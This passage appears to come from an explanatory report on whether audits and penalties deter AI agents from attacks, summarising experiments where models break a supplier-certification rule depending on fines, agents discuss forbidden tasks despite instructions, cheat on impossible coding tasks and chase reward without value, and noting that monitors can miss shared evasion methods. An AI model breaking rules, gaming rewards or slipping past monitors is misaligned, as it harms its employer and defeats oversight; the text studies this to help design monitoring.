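Some attacks by AI agents begin with a person who misuses the agent or plants instructions for it to read. That person can weigh gains against losses like any other attacker, but may be hard to identify or punish. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu warn that when penalties are hard to enforce, a detector is worth less than their model predicts.

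If the agent itself is the source of the attack, deterrence requires it to know about the monitoring and to act on what might happen if it is caught. Experiments give mixed results. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models choose a supplier under a rule that required environmental certification. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. The researchers told the models about different fines and chances of an audit.

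By the deterrence formula, a $7,200 fine should work if the chance of an audit is above one third, while a $2,400 fine can at most cancel the saving. Gemini 3 Flash followed this pattern when a fine was mentioned. It complied 34% of the time when the fine was $2,400 and an audit was unlikely, and every time when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. But it also complied every time when the rule was stated as a command with no fine, so for some models, announcing weak enforcement is worse than announcing none. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied with the command every time, with or without the small fine.

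News of enforcement against others had a large effect on some models. For Grok 4.1 Fast, news that another company had been fined raised compliance under weak enforcement from 8% to 92%. These results are only indirect evidence about attacks, because the agent's employer would pay the fines and the agent openly mentioned the rule in 96% of the violations.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested the effect of announcing monitoring without stating a penalty. They gave 420 teams of three agents coding tasks that no honest program could pass, and told the agents not to discuss their tasks. They told half the teams that a human auditor reviewed their chat. Those teams discussed their tasks twice as much as the others. Perhaps the notice drew attention to the chat, or made it seem like a place to report problems. In the same researchers' earlier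 study, a notice that an auditor would review file changes had only weak effects on cheating.

Audits can also change a model's behaviour through training, without the model calculating any risk. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent audits reduced rent-seeking, the pursuit of reward without matching value, in experiments mainly on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. But training against a monitor may favour harmful behaviour that the monitor misses over harmless behaviour.

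A company can't safely assume that its agents respond to deterrence in the way its formula predicts. It can test this by varying what it tells the agents about audits and penalties, then repeat the test when it changes models. Until it has that evidence, it should value monitoring by the attacks it catches and treat any deterrence of the agents as a bonus.

Even without deterrence, one catch can stop many attacks, because agents that run on the same model are in effect copies of one another, and the company can withdraw that model. If all 100 attacks in a month came from one model and the monitor had an independent 9.2% chance of flagging each, it would almost certainly flag at least one. But copies are also likely to share methods, so a monitor that misses one of their attacks may miss them all.
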